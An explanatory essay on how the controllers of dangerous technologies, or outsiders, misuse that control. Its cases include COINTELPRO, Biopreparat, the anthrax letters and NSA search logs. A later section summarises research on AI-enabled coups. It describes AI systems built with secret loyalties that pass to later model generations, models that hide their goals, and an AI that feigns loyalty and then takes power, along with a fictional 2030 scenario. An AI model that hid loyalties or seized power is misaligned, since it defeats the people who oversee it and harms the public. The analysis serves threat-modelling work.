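# Internal abuse and outside exploitation of centralised control over dangerous technologies

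## Why control is centralised and the two ways it can be abused

Centralised control over a dangerous technology means that one body alone holds the technology or the data needed to police it. A technology is dangerous if its misuse could cause mass harm. Examples include nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, as well as the surveillance systems and hacking tools that states use to catch people who misuse such technologies. The body in charge, called the central authority, may be a government agency, a company or an international organisation. Nuclear-armed states keep their warheads under a national command. Several AI companies keep the weights of their strongest models private. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Some people want to go further and put the most advanced AI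 work into a single project.

Centralising control over a dangerous technology is appealing because fewer people then have the chance to misuse it. But the leaders and staff of the controlling authority may use its power for purposes it was not granted for, which is internal abuse. Outsiders may also gain access to the authority's people, data or tools and use them for their own purposes. This is called external exploitation.

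### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the most general argument for central control. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

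The main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose instead that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not explain the danger to colleagues without spreading the idea. A government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the physicists who lost their jobs would work out why. Careless or disgruntled employees at government laboratories would leak the secret, spies would carry it abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it on their own. Police could confiscate some glass and batteries, but never all of them. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are still destroyed, and governments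 resort to paid informants, police raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring.

Bostrom argues that hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity will move a few people to almost any act, however self-defeating, including blowing up a city. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a part of this group that no punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion, that is over eight thousand people.

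The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, Bostrom proposes, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means something no less bad than losing 15 per cent of humanity, or than a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

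1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states see vital security interests at stake.
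3. Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom sees little hope in changing the third part. For some technologies a single remaining destroyer would be enough, and halving the residual might cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. Halting all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. That leaves the other two parts. Preventive policing deals with individuals and small groups, while global governance deals with states, for instance where a new weapon gives a large advantage to whichever side strikes first. Some dangers call for both. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would leave everyone exposed.

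In Bostrom's sketch of the policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers in large monitoring stations review anything suspicious and can send police or a drone. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. It would have to be in place before the danger appeared, because a blog post explaining how to misuse a published laboratory result might leave hours or days to respond, and a surveillance system takes years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity early and leaving most of it switched off.

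Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could do harm, but the paper does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and it mostly sets the harms aside as already well known. It does warn that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. A world government would be a "single point of failure", because once a pernicious ideology or a special interest had captured it, no rival state would be left to try something better. Even a system on standby is "turnkey totalitarianism", whether or not its builders intend to activate it. At the 2019 TED conference, as Futurism reported in *Big Brother*, Bostrom spoke of "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". Bostrom still argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and that some added risk of tyranny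 might be worth bearing.

More recent writing on AI covers both parts of the problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that rapid AI-driven growth will make global government more likely, and that its constitution would then last for an extremely long time because no other state would compete with it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how to design surveillance that reduces large-scale risks with minimal room for abuse. The physicist Michael Nielsen sketched one answer, which he called "provably beneficial surveillance", in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023).

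In a 2018 blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the danger is real enough to justify centralised control. He had not seen a data series showing that guns, germs, poisons or computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though people often warn that they do. The post also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index climbs steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

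The reply is that Bostrom's claim is about balls still in the urn, and that a flat record is what people would see before anyone drew a black one. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, but declared as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. This is a fair answer, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to test. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and accepts that the case for surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. A flat record is some reason to set that probability lower. The reply also doesn't answer Hanson's further complaint that an unlikely catastrophe that calls for more government has to be weighed against the unlikely catastrophes that more government would bring.

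Abuse could even increase the danger. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that creeping totalitarianism would radicalise more people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual. (Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, is persecuted during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.) Ćirković relies on the novel and on scholarship about totalitarian regimes, so the size of the effect is unknown. Ćirković also defends Bostrom by arguing that the proposed measures become more oppressive only in proportion to the threat. That defence is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's own point about timing, because nobody can scale a system to a threat that has not yet appeared.

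### Internal abuse and external exploitation

States and companies already run centralised systems of this kind, so the question of abuse arises whether or not any of this is settled. Three questions help to sort the ways people misuse these systems: whether the person acting is inside or outside the authority, whose purpose the act serves, and whether the person who reached the data or tool had authorised access.

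In internal abuse, an authority's leaders or staff use its power for purposes other than those for which it was granted. They usually have authorised access. In external exploitation, the abuse serves an outsider's purpose. The outsider may break in without authorisation or work through an insider, meaning anyone with authorised access, including contractors. Authorised access is permission to use a system, but it does not make every use proper.

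Four invented cases illustrate the definitions. In the first, the director of a surveillance agency orders analysts to pull the phone records of rivals for the director's job. This is internal abuse because the director is part of the authority and has the right to use its systems, but is using them for personal advantage.

A clerk at the same agency looks up where a former partner now lives. The stakes and the clerk's rank are far lower, but the answers to the three questions are the same, and the case belongs to the same class. This example is close to real cases. Ben Garfinkel said in a 2018 talk on surveillance that looking up partners and exes was apparently common enough at the US National Security Agency for staff to have a word for it, "LoveInt".

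Suppose a technician takes a bribe from a foreign intelligence service and copies a file for it. The questions have different answers in this case. The technician is an insider with authorised access, like the clerk, but the file serves the foreign service. Because the technician makes money by selling someone else the use of the authority's data, this is external exploitation. The distinction matters in practice because the agency can dismiss the technician, but the foreign service will still be looking for another.

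Suppose a court orders a company that stores the private messages of millions of people to give one customer's messages to the police, and the company complies. This is legal compulsion, a binding order from a state that makes a firm hand over data, access or technology. It is hard to call this internal abuse, because the staff who copy the messages have no purpose of their own in doing so. It resembles external exploitation in that the purpose comes from outside, but the order is lawful and nobody broke in or took a bribe. The company may also be unwilling, and unlike a technician who is offered a bribe, it faces penalties if it refuses. The three questions also cannot be used to tell whether the order is a good one, because the company's engineers would go through the same steps whether the police were after a murderer or, under a different government, the organiser of a peaceful protest.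 Legal compulsion therefore needs separate treatment.

### Power to act and copyable secrets

A central authority can hold power to act and copyable secrets, and the risk of abuse works differently for each. Power to act includes the ability to watch a population, arrest people or launch a weapon. A copyable secret is information that does its full harm once a single copy escapes, such as a model's weights, or a weapon design in a world where the materials are easy to get.

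Using power to act may take many people, while a leak takes only one. Bostrom's tags are useless without officers to watch the feeds and police to make the arrests, and any of them might refuse, stall or tell a journalist. To use made-up figures, if an abuse needs ten people and each would go along with a probability of one half, the chance that all ten do is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If a thousand people can copy a secret, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With five thousand people it is over 99 per cent. Adding people therefore makes abuse less likely if the abuser needs their cooperation, but makes a leak more likely if they hold the secret. Both calculations assume that people decide independently, but ten officers who fear the same boss may all comply.

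Bostrom makes the point about leaks in a note, and adds that the leaker need not be malicious. When many well-meaning people each decide separately whether to publish something, the one who most overrates the benefits is the one who does. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* printed secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. The article's writer, Howard Morland, believed that secrecy was protecting the nuclear establishment.

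The two also differ in what anyone can do afterwards. A government can sack a director and shut down a programme if someone outside the director's control still has the power to do so, but nobody can be sure of retrieving every copy of a stolen file. How much a leak matters depends on what else the thief needs. Spies in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, helped the Soviet Union build its own, but Bostrom notes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Even with their help, it still had to produce the plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run them.

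The power to act does not always depend on many people, either. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Automation could further reduce the number of people needed. Today a ruler who turned on the population would risk revolt and economic collapse. Bostrom imagines a centralised AI police force that could put down any resistance and robots that could replace the workers, which would weaken both restraints. If that happens, one person's decision will be enough for an abuse of power, as it is for a leak. However, Bostrom also thinks such a ruler would often have less reason to kill, being both safer and richer.

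Many authorities control something that they could abuse and that others could steal. A surveillance database, for example, lets its owner act against people, but a single employee can also copy it. This makes safeguards awkward to design, because the usual remedy for abuse of power is to involve more people, while the usual remedy for leaks is to involve fewer. Some safeguards avoid this conflict. A judge who must approve each search, for instance, can block the director without holding a copy of the database.

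## Leaders who turn the authority's power to their own ends

An authority's leaders are the insiders best placed to abuse its power, because they decide what counts as proper use. The abuse can develop in stages. In an emergency, politicians and the public let an agency do whatever seems necessary. Secrecy, which some of the work needs, hides what the agency's officials do with that freedom. The officials then widen their idea of the threat until it includes people or activities that nobody had in mind at the start. Meanwhile, officials who might have refused to take part leave, lose their posts or never rise high enough to have influence. Two Cold War programmes, one in a democracy and the other in a one-party state, went through most of these stages.

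### COINTELPRO

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was a set of secret campaigns that the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran against American political groups from 1956 to 1971. The main account is *COINTELPRO* (1976), by the Senate's Church Committee, whose staff studied more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents and questioned many of the agents. FBI headquarters approved 2,370 actions. Some were silly, such as mailing *Reader's Digest* articles to college administrators. In others, agents wrote anonymous letters accusing targets of adultery, tried to get people sacked, or spread false stories that members of violent groups were police informers. One section chief believed that the informer stories had not led to any deaths, but when investigators asked whether that was luck or planning, he replied that "it just happened that way".

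The emergency was the fear of Soviet subversion. The FBI had evidence that the American Communist Party had taken part in Soviet espionage until the late 1940s. No statute authorised the campaigns, but the head of the COINTELPRO unit recalled a general public attitude of "Leave it to the FBI". Supreme Court rulings then made it practically impossible to prosecute party members under the Smith Act, a law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. FBI officials took this as a reason to work outside the law, turning to methods they had used against foreign spies in wartime.

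Nobody outside the bureau was supposed to know about the campaigns, and inside it officials told only those who needed to know. Officials did hint at the campaign against the Communist Party or, later, the one against the Ku Klux Klan to several attorneys general, some presidential advisers and, in 1958, the cabinet. They did not mention the techniques that could seriously hurt people. There is no record that anyone who received these hints asked to know more, and the bureau treated their silence as permission. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the bureau was doing. Another said that, as a matter of political reality, he could not have stopped it.

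| Campaign | Dates | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | 1956–71 | Party members and, from 1960, people allegedly under the party's influence |
| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | Members, and outsiders who sponsored anti-war marches alongside the party |
| White Hate Groups | 1964–71 | 17 Klan organisations and 9 others, such as the American Nazi Party |
| Black Nationalist Hate Groups | 1967–71 | Groups from the Black Panthers to the non-violent Southern Christian Leadership Conference, and most black student groups |
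| New Left | 1968–71 | Student radicals, underground newspapers and the whole of Antioch College |

The choice of targets grew looser over time. In March 1960 headquarters told field offices to stop Communists from infiltrating other organisations, which ranged from a national civil rights association to a scout troop. Agents soon began targeting people who took positions that Communists also supported, such as school integration. The bureau also went after the Socialist Workers Party, apparently partly to be even-handed, since it already had a campaign against the rival Communists. The party had no known part in espionage, and the bureau later conceded that the party had never engaged in organised violence. By 1968 nobody at the bureau could define the "New Left" except as "more or less an attitude". A programme does not have to widen in this way. The Klan campaign was the only one of the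 five in which agents kept, with few exceptions, to the groups on the original list, and the bureau attributed this to good informers.

Officials in other agencies also gradually turned their powers to political ends, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). Tom Charles Huston, who in 1970 had coordinated a plan to expand illegal domestic spying, said the targets could shift from "the kid with a bomb" to a young protester with a placard, and finally to anyone whose bumper sticker backed the rival candidate. Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's let agencies handle essentially political intelligence. Lyndon Johnson, for instance, asked the FBI for checks on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election.

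From late 1963 until Martin Luther King's death in 1968, FBI officials tried to destroy him as a civil rights leader. They posted him a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that King and his advisers read as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself. In early 1968, headquarters justified the campaign to its field offices on the grounds that King, who was still peaceful, might one day abandon non-violence.

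The FBI's leaders did not need to purge their staff to misuse the bureau's powers. William Sullivan, who headed its intelligence division for ten years, testified that he never heard anybody, himself included, ask whether what they had agreed to do was lawful or moral. Field staff did sometimes disagree. In 1964 the New York office reported that one of Martin Luther King's advisers had no sympathy for the Communist Party. Headquarters replied that there was no substantial evidence that he was anti-Communist either, and ordered the investigation to continue. Years later, many of those involved still believed they had done right, though nobody had granted them their powers for these ends. A leader's sincerity is therefore not much of a safeguard against misuse.

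The bureau's wider domestic surveillance also achieved little. Its headquarters had built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, and at one point officials kept a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. Congress's auditors estimated that only 1.3 per cent of 17,528 investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a prosecution and conviction. The FBI objected that the figure left out investigations of groups, and its informers did foil some plots, including one to dynamite two city blocks. Those successes came from watching violent people, which the Church Committee wanted the bureau to keep doing.

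The FBI closed its remaining COINTELPRO campaigns on 27 April 1971 "for security reasons", under the threat of public exposure. The order still allowed individual actions in exceptional circumstances, and the Church Committee learned of three later cases. There may have been others, but finding them would have meant searching every FBI case file.

### Biopreparat

When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, it was already in breach of the treaty, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the breach to a decision by Soviet leaders, made between 1969 and 1971, to use the new technique of genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful to the military than natural strains. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, outwardly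 a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered its creation, although the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* gives its founding date as 1973.

Biopreparat grew to some forty research and production sites. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a wider count that includes other civilian bodies: nearly 50 institutes and plants, plus five military facilities. Estimates of the peak workforce generally fall between 25,000 and 60,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* Soviet work on germ weapons had begun by 1928 and continued until September 1992, a span of about 65 years. The American programme lasted 27 years, according to Chas Bartolome's *Biopreparat* (2022).

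The emergency in this case was a supposed American threat. President Nixon had ended the US programme in November 1969, and journalists watched the disposal of the weapons, but Soviet officials distrusted the announcement. Officers of the KGB, the security service, told scientists that the Americans were continuing their programme and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas writes that Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, also played a large part. According to a defector, Ovchinnikov wrote to the party leadership in 1970 or early 1971 to propose an effort on the scale of the Soviet nuclear programme. Several former weapons scientists said he wanted the political power and research money that a military programme would bring, and had no personal interest in such weapons.

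If the scientists who later talked were right, the ambition of one scientist, Ovchinnikov, helped to create the world's largest germ-weapons programme. But their account of his motives is hearsay, because they were not senior enough to know how the decision came about, and the official documents remain secret.

The programme was classified even more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. Leonid Brezhnev and the rest of the Politburo left military matters to the Ministry of Defence, where only a few people knew about the germ weapons, so hardly anyone was in a position to object. This also helps explain how so large a workforce kept the secret. At the leak rate imagined earlier, one person in a thousand each year, 25,000 employees would produce about 25 leakers a year. But officials had divided up the work so that most employees knew only their own part. Anyone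 who wanted to tell the world also had to get out of the country first.

While FBI officials had widened their list of enemies, Soviet officials redescribed building a forbidden weapon as defence against the Americans. The current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute still speaks of "biosecurity programs", and under Vladimir Putin senior Russian officials have said that the programme was strictly defensive and broke no law.

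The Soviet purge came decades before the treaty. Stalin purged Yakov Fishman, who had founded the programme, in 1937, and the secret police arrested many microbiologists and put some of them to work in prison laboratories. The terror reached far beyond biology, so it would be wrong to see it as a step towards Biopreparat. By Brezhnev's time the party controlled scientists more quietly, by having its committees approve appointments from the president of the Academy of Sciences down to the librarian of an institute. A scientist known for refusing orders was unlikely to get a laboratory.

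The full extent of the programme came out only when senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the offensive work to stop. Zilinskas believes parts of it continue.

### Could such rule become permanent?

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether a totalitarian government could last permanently. Such governments set out to remake human behaviour, turning people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. In the twentieth century they killed over 100 million civilians, and Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power.

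In his own summary on Econlib (2005), Caplan concentrates on what happens when a ruler dies. A totalitarian state lasts only if each leader hands over to someone equally committed. While free countries exist, the state will fall dangerously behind them unless its future leaders have some contact with the outside world, but what they see there weakens their belief. Two developments could free rulers from this dilemma. One is technology that solves the succession problem, such as a drug that greatly prolongs a ruler's life. The other is world government, which would have no rivals to keep up with. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the great political danger, whereas Bostrom sees stronger global governance as part of the cure for some catastrophes.

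History only partly supports the premise about succession. North Korea's rulers have passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, even though the country borders a free and far richer South Korea. North Korea fell behind, as Caplan's reasoning predicts, but so far that has not brought the regime down. A change of leader also does not necessarily end an abuse. The Soviet germ-weapons programme outlasted Stalin, Khrushchev and Brezhnev, and stopped only after the Soviet Union broke up.

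The political scientists Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, explain long-lived regimes differently. Regimes that come to power through rebellion tend to be very durable, which Meng and Paine attribute to rulers sharing power with the commanders they fought beside. This kind of durability depends on other people who can bargain with the ruler and refuse, rather than on a true believer at the top.

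Permanent rule would also take more than a reliable heir. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an analysis by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists four other things a regime would have to do: dominate a large part of the world, and then end outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. How unlikely this is depends on whether success at one stage makes the next easier. To use made-up odds, if each stage had an independent one-in-five chance, the chance of all four would be 0.2⁴, or about 1 in 600. If a regime that had achieved dominance then had a four-in-five chance at each of the other stages, the chance of all four would be 0.2 × 0.8³, or about 1 in 10. The stages probably are connected, since dissidents under a world government would have no free country to flee to. Nobody has good estimates of the real odds, though, and Caplan's argument is better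 evidence about which developments to avoid than about how likely the outcome is.

### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler with no foreign rivals would still need armed guards, who might pursue their own aims. Machiavelli warned that a capable mercenary captain would pursue his own greatness and an incapable one would ruin his employer. Guards strong enough to protect a state are also strong enough to overthrow its government, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. On the older view, a serious outside threat makes a coup more likely because it forces the ruler to build up the army.

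McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this reasoning leaves out a risk to the general, who must face the same outside threat after seizing power and may lose. In their model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how much to spend on the army. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is left in charge then fights the threat. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, the general's present position is worth b, which is less than 1, and death or prison is worth 0. Attempting a coup lowers the general's payoff by c whether or not it succeeds.

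Let s be the strength of the army, which is the general's competence multiplied by the army's resources, and let T be the size of the outside threat. The ruler's own guard has a strength of 1. The army defeats the guard with probability s/(s + 1), and the outside threat with probability s/(s + T). A loyal general can therefore expect b × s/(s + T). A general who attempts a coup has to win twice, and can expect [s/(s + 1)] × [s/(s + T)] − c. Comparing the two shows that the general stays loyal when

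T ≥ (s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − (b + c)].

As an example that is not in the paper, suppose b is 0.5, c is 0.1 and s is 4. The general then stays loyal if the threat is 8 or more. Against a threat of 4, loyalty is worth 0.25 and a coup 0.30, so the general rebels. Against a threat of 12, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup only 0.10, so the general stays loyal. This is because power is worth less to someone who will probably lose it to an invader, while the cost of the coup stays the same.

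If both sides know how large the threat is, the ruler in the model can always prevent a coup by limiting the army's resources, though this sometimes leaves the army too weak for its job. If only the general knows, the ruler may give the army too little or too much. A ruler who expects a small threat and spends little keeps the army's loyalty but leaves the country unprepared for a large one. A ruler who expects a large threat spends more, and if the threat is small, the general has both the means and the motive for a coup. In the example, the ruler expects a threat of 12 and builds an army of strength 4, but the general knows the threat is only 4. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about the threat, rather than the threat itself, drives disloyalty.

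Consistent with the model, two studies cited by McMahon and Slantchev found that coups are less likely when a country is at war or in an international crisis, although wars and crises also change many other things. Another difficulty for the model is that soldiers can betray a ruler without staging a coup. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that they can decline to put down an uprising, and that competent armies have less reason to save the ruler because they often survive a change of regime intact.

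Like the general, the staff of any agency that polices a dangerous technology have private knowledge, since they usually know better than outsiders how serious the danger is. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, told Congress that Communist influence on the civil rights movement was "vitally important". The bureau's analysts had first called the Communists' efforts an "obvious failure", and according to the Church Committee the facts had not changed significantly in between. Zilinskas reports that Soviet military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength, which helped to secure money for weapons. Neither agency attempted a coup, but their officials gained money or latitude by controlling what other people knew about the threat.

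McMahon and Slantchev's model is about loyalty to the ruler, which does not always serve the public. When the ruler is abusing power, loyal generals make the abuse easier. A grave threat could then help an abusive leader both by justifying emergency powers and by keeping the generals loyal.

### AI and the ruler's need for other people

Hoover needed agents and Brezhnev needed scientists, but Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI will remove the need for such human help. Bostrom's AI police and robot workers would protect a ruler already in power, but the same technology could also help someone take power. A coup today requires human soldiers to cooperate. If AI systems and robots could replace soldiers, civil servants and workers, a small group or even one person could seize a country and hold it. The three researchers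 are concerned with AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. This was well beyond the AI that existed when they wrote in April 2025, but they noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. The paper describes three risk factors.

One risk is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to an institution's leader. This could happen without anyone plotting it. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that they obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which takes priority. In some situations, the robots will then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

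A leader could also use AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their institution but really work for someone else. The Forethought researchers worry most about the heads of AI companies. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, few employees would be able to notice if a chief executive had asked for such a loyalty, and each generation of systems could pass it on to the next. An army might eventually buy systems that answered to someone outside its chain of command. Researchers have already trained models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, though in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover.

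The third factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. If everyone had equally capable AI, rival groups could limit one another's power. But developers are unlikely to release their most dangerous capabilities to the public, and as AI takes over their research, fewer employees will need access to the strongest systems. A few executives or officials might then have far better strategic advice and hacking tools than anyone else. They would not need to control a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

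The three can reinforce one another. In the report's fictional example, the US government puts all its most advanced AI work into a single project in 2030. The director replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. No outside body has the skill to detect this loyalty. The army deploys the systems, and the director uses them to surround the White House.

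Such systems would change the guardianship dilemma but not remove it. A ruler whose soldiers were truly loyal machines would have no ambitious general to fear, but would have to trust the machines' builder, who would know something about them that the ruler did not. AI might also make a coup easier, since a plotter would have fewer people to recruit. If the cost of a coup in the earlier example falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the threat needed to keep the general loyal rises from 8 to 20. McMahon and Slantchev did not design their model for this purpose, so the figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

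AI could also weaken both limits Caplan relies on. The Forethought researchers suggest that a successful plotter could set AI systems to pursue the same goals far into the future, which would make an heir unnecessary. And if rapid progress in AI gave one country overwhelming power, whoever seized that country might then dominate the others.

One objection is that armed forces test new equipment carefully and will be slow to hand weapons over to machines. The reply is that competition with other countries will push them to hurry, and that a coup does not require the whole army to be automated. Testing may also come too late if a loyalty enters the company's internal systems long before any sale to the military. Testing might still work if detection methods improve fast enough, which the researchers accept is possible, but they fear that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are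 auditing, or too little access to its models and training data.

A coup would still be possible even if developers could not control advanced AI well enough to make it loyal to anybody, as some may suspect. A plotter could use a system that merely appeared loyal, and the coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. Plotters would be less tempted to use a system that was obviously unreliable.

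Leaders have to replace their staff while they still depend on them, and during that period people can refuse to install the new systems. The report includes such resistance in one scenario, where a popular president fills the executive branch with obedient AI despite resignations and an outcry in the press, and the courts allow it. This is hypothetical, but the history of COINTELPRO makes it easier to believe, because so few of the people who could have objected did so.

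How much protection would be lost depends partly on how well human reluctance has checked power in the past. The case that it has been a crucial check is strongest for coups. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt them, which Forethought's researchers attribute to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that others share it. The case is weaker for secret surveillance and secret weapons, where thousands of people cooperated for years. A well-designed AI might refuse more dependably than the FBI's staff did, and the researchers recommend training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. A leader determined to seize power would try to remove such rules, but the researchers reply that no leader could remove all of the safeguards alone, and that some would never consider a coup without a clear opportunity. Both replies depend on the rules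 being in place before the systems are capable enough to help.

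## Misuse by individual members of staff

Hoover needed other people's help, but a member of staff with a laboratory key or a database login may be able to misuse that access alone, in ways that no superior intended. (Staff who do so for an outsider, as spies do, are covered under external exploitation.) The motive is often petty, such as jealousy or curiosity, but the harm depends on what the access lets them do.

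### The anthrax letters

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), 22 people developed anthrax between 4 October and 20 November. Eleven of them had inhaled the spores, including the five who died.

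The FBI eventually settled on Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins died in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing their case. Officials closed the investigation in February 2010. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* named Ivins as the only culprit, and its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) explained how officials had ruled out an earlier suspect, the scientist Steven Hatfill.

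Part of the case against Ivins was genetic evidence. Investigators said that by 2007 they had "conclusively determined" which batch of spores the anthrax in the letters came from, and that Ivins had made and looked after that batch. The National Academies' review of this work, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, concluded that the scientific evidence by itself could not settle where the anthrax had come from. Officials replied in the Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review* that the science had given them a critical lead, and that the investigation as a whole had identified Ivins.

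Both statements can be true. Ivins's colleagues also had access to the spores, so even a perfect match would have identified only a laboratory, and the FBI always needed other evidence to identify the sender. No jury ever weighed that evidence. Ivins probably sent the letters, but conclusions drawn from the case can be no more certain than that.

The nuclear security scholars Bunn and Sagan (2014) accept in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that Ivins was the most likely sender, and think his main motive was to revive national interest in the threat of anthrax. Ivins had helped develop a controversial vaccine, received fees from related patents and wanted to impress a colleague. Bunn and Sagan doubt that he meant to kill many people, because someone with his skill could have killed far more. If they are right, Ivins did not belong to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, and a security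 officer looking for would-be mass murderers or al-Qaeda sympathisers would have had no reason to stop him.

The laboratory's purpose was to protect people from anthrax. To show that a vaccine works, scientists must expose animals to dangerous spores, so someone has to grow the spores, store them and learn to handle them safely. Each person who does this acquires most of what an attacker would need. The defensive work therefore preserved the material and the expertise long after Nixon had ended the weapons programme.

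As a made-up example of the effect of expanding such work, suppose that each trained person has a one-in-100,000 chance of misusing anthrax in a given year. The expected number of attacks is then 0.001 a year with 100 trained people and 0.03 with 3,000. Screening that removes two-thirds of the dangerous people lowers the second figure to 0.01, which is still ten times the first. A defensive programme can be worth this risk if it saves enough lives when a foreign state or a terrorist group attacks. But American spending on biodefence rose steeply after 2001, so if the FBI was right about the motive, the attack would have brought about the expansion the attacker wanted and given more people the means to repeat it.

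### Counting misuse of surveillance

One attack is weak evidence of how often staff misuse what they have access to. Surveillance agencies can provide better evidence, because their computers usually log who searched for what.

In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) reported 12 confirmed cases since January 2003 in which someone intentionally misused the agency's interception systems, and three more allegations that were pending. At least eight of the 12 cases involved a spouse, lover or former partner. One woman had the agency collect calls from a number she had found in her husband's phone. A member of the military looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day of access, and later said he had wanted to practise. In another case, an analyst searched a country's telephone numbers to help with learning its language.

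| How the case came to light | Cases | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of search records | 4 | Four days in one case, the same year in the others |
| Polygraph test, or preparation for one | 3 | Two years and seven years; not given for the third |
| Other confession | 2 | The same year |
| Tip from a colleague of a woman under surveillance | 1 | About five years |
| Not stated | 2 | About a year in one case; not given for the other |

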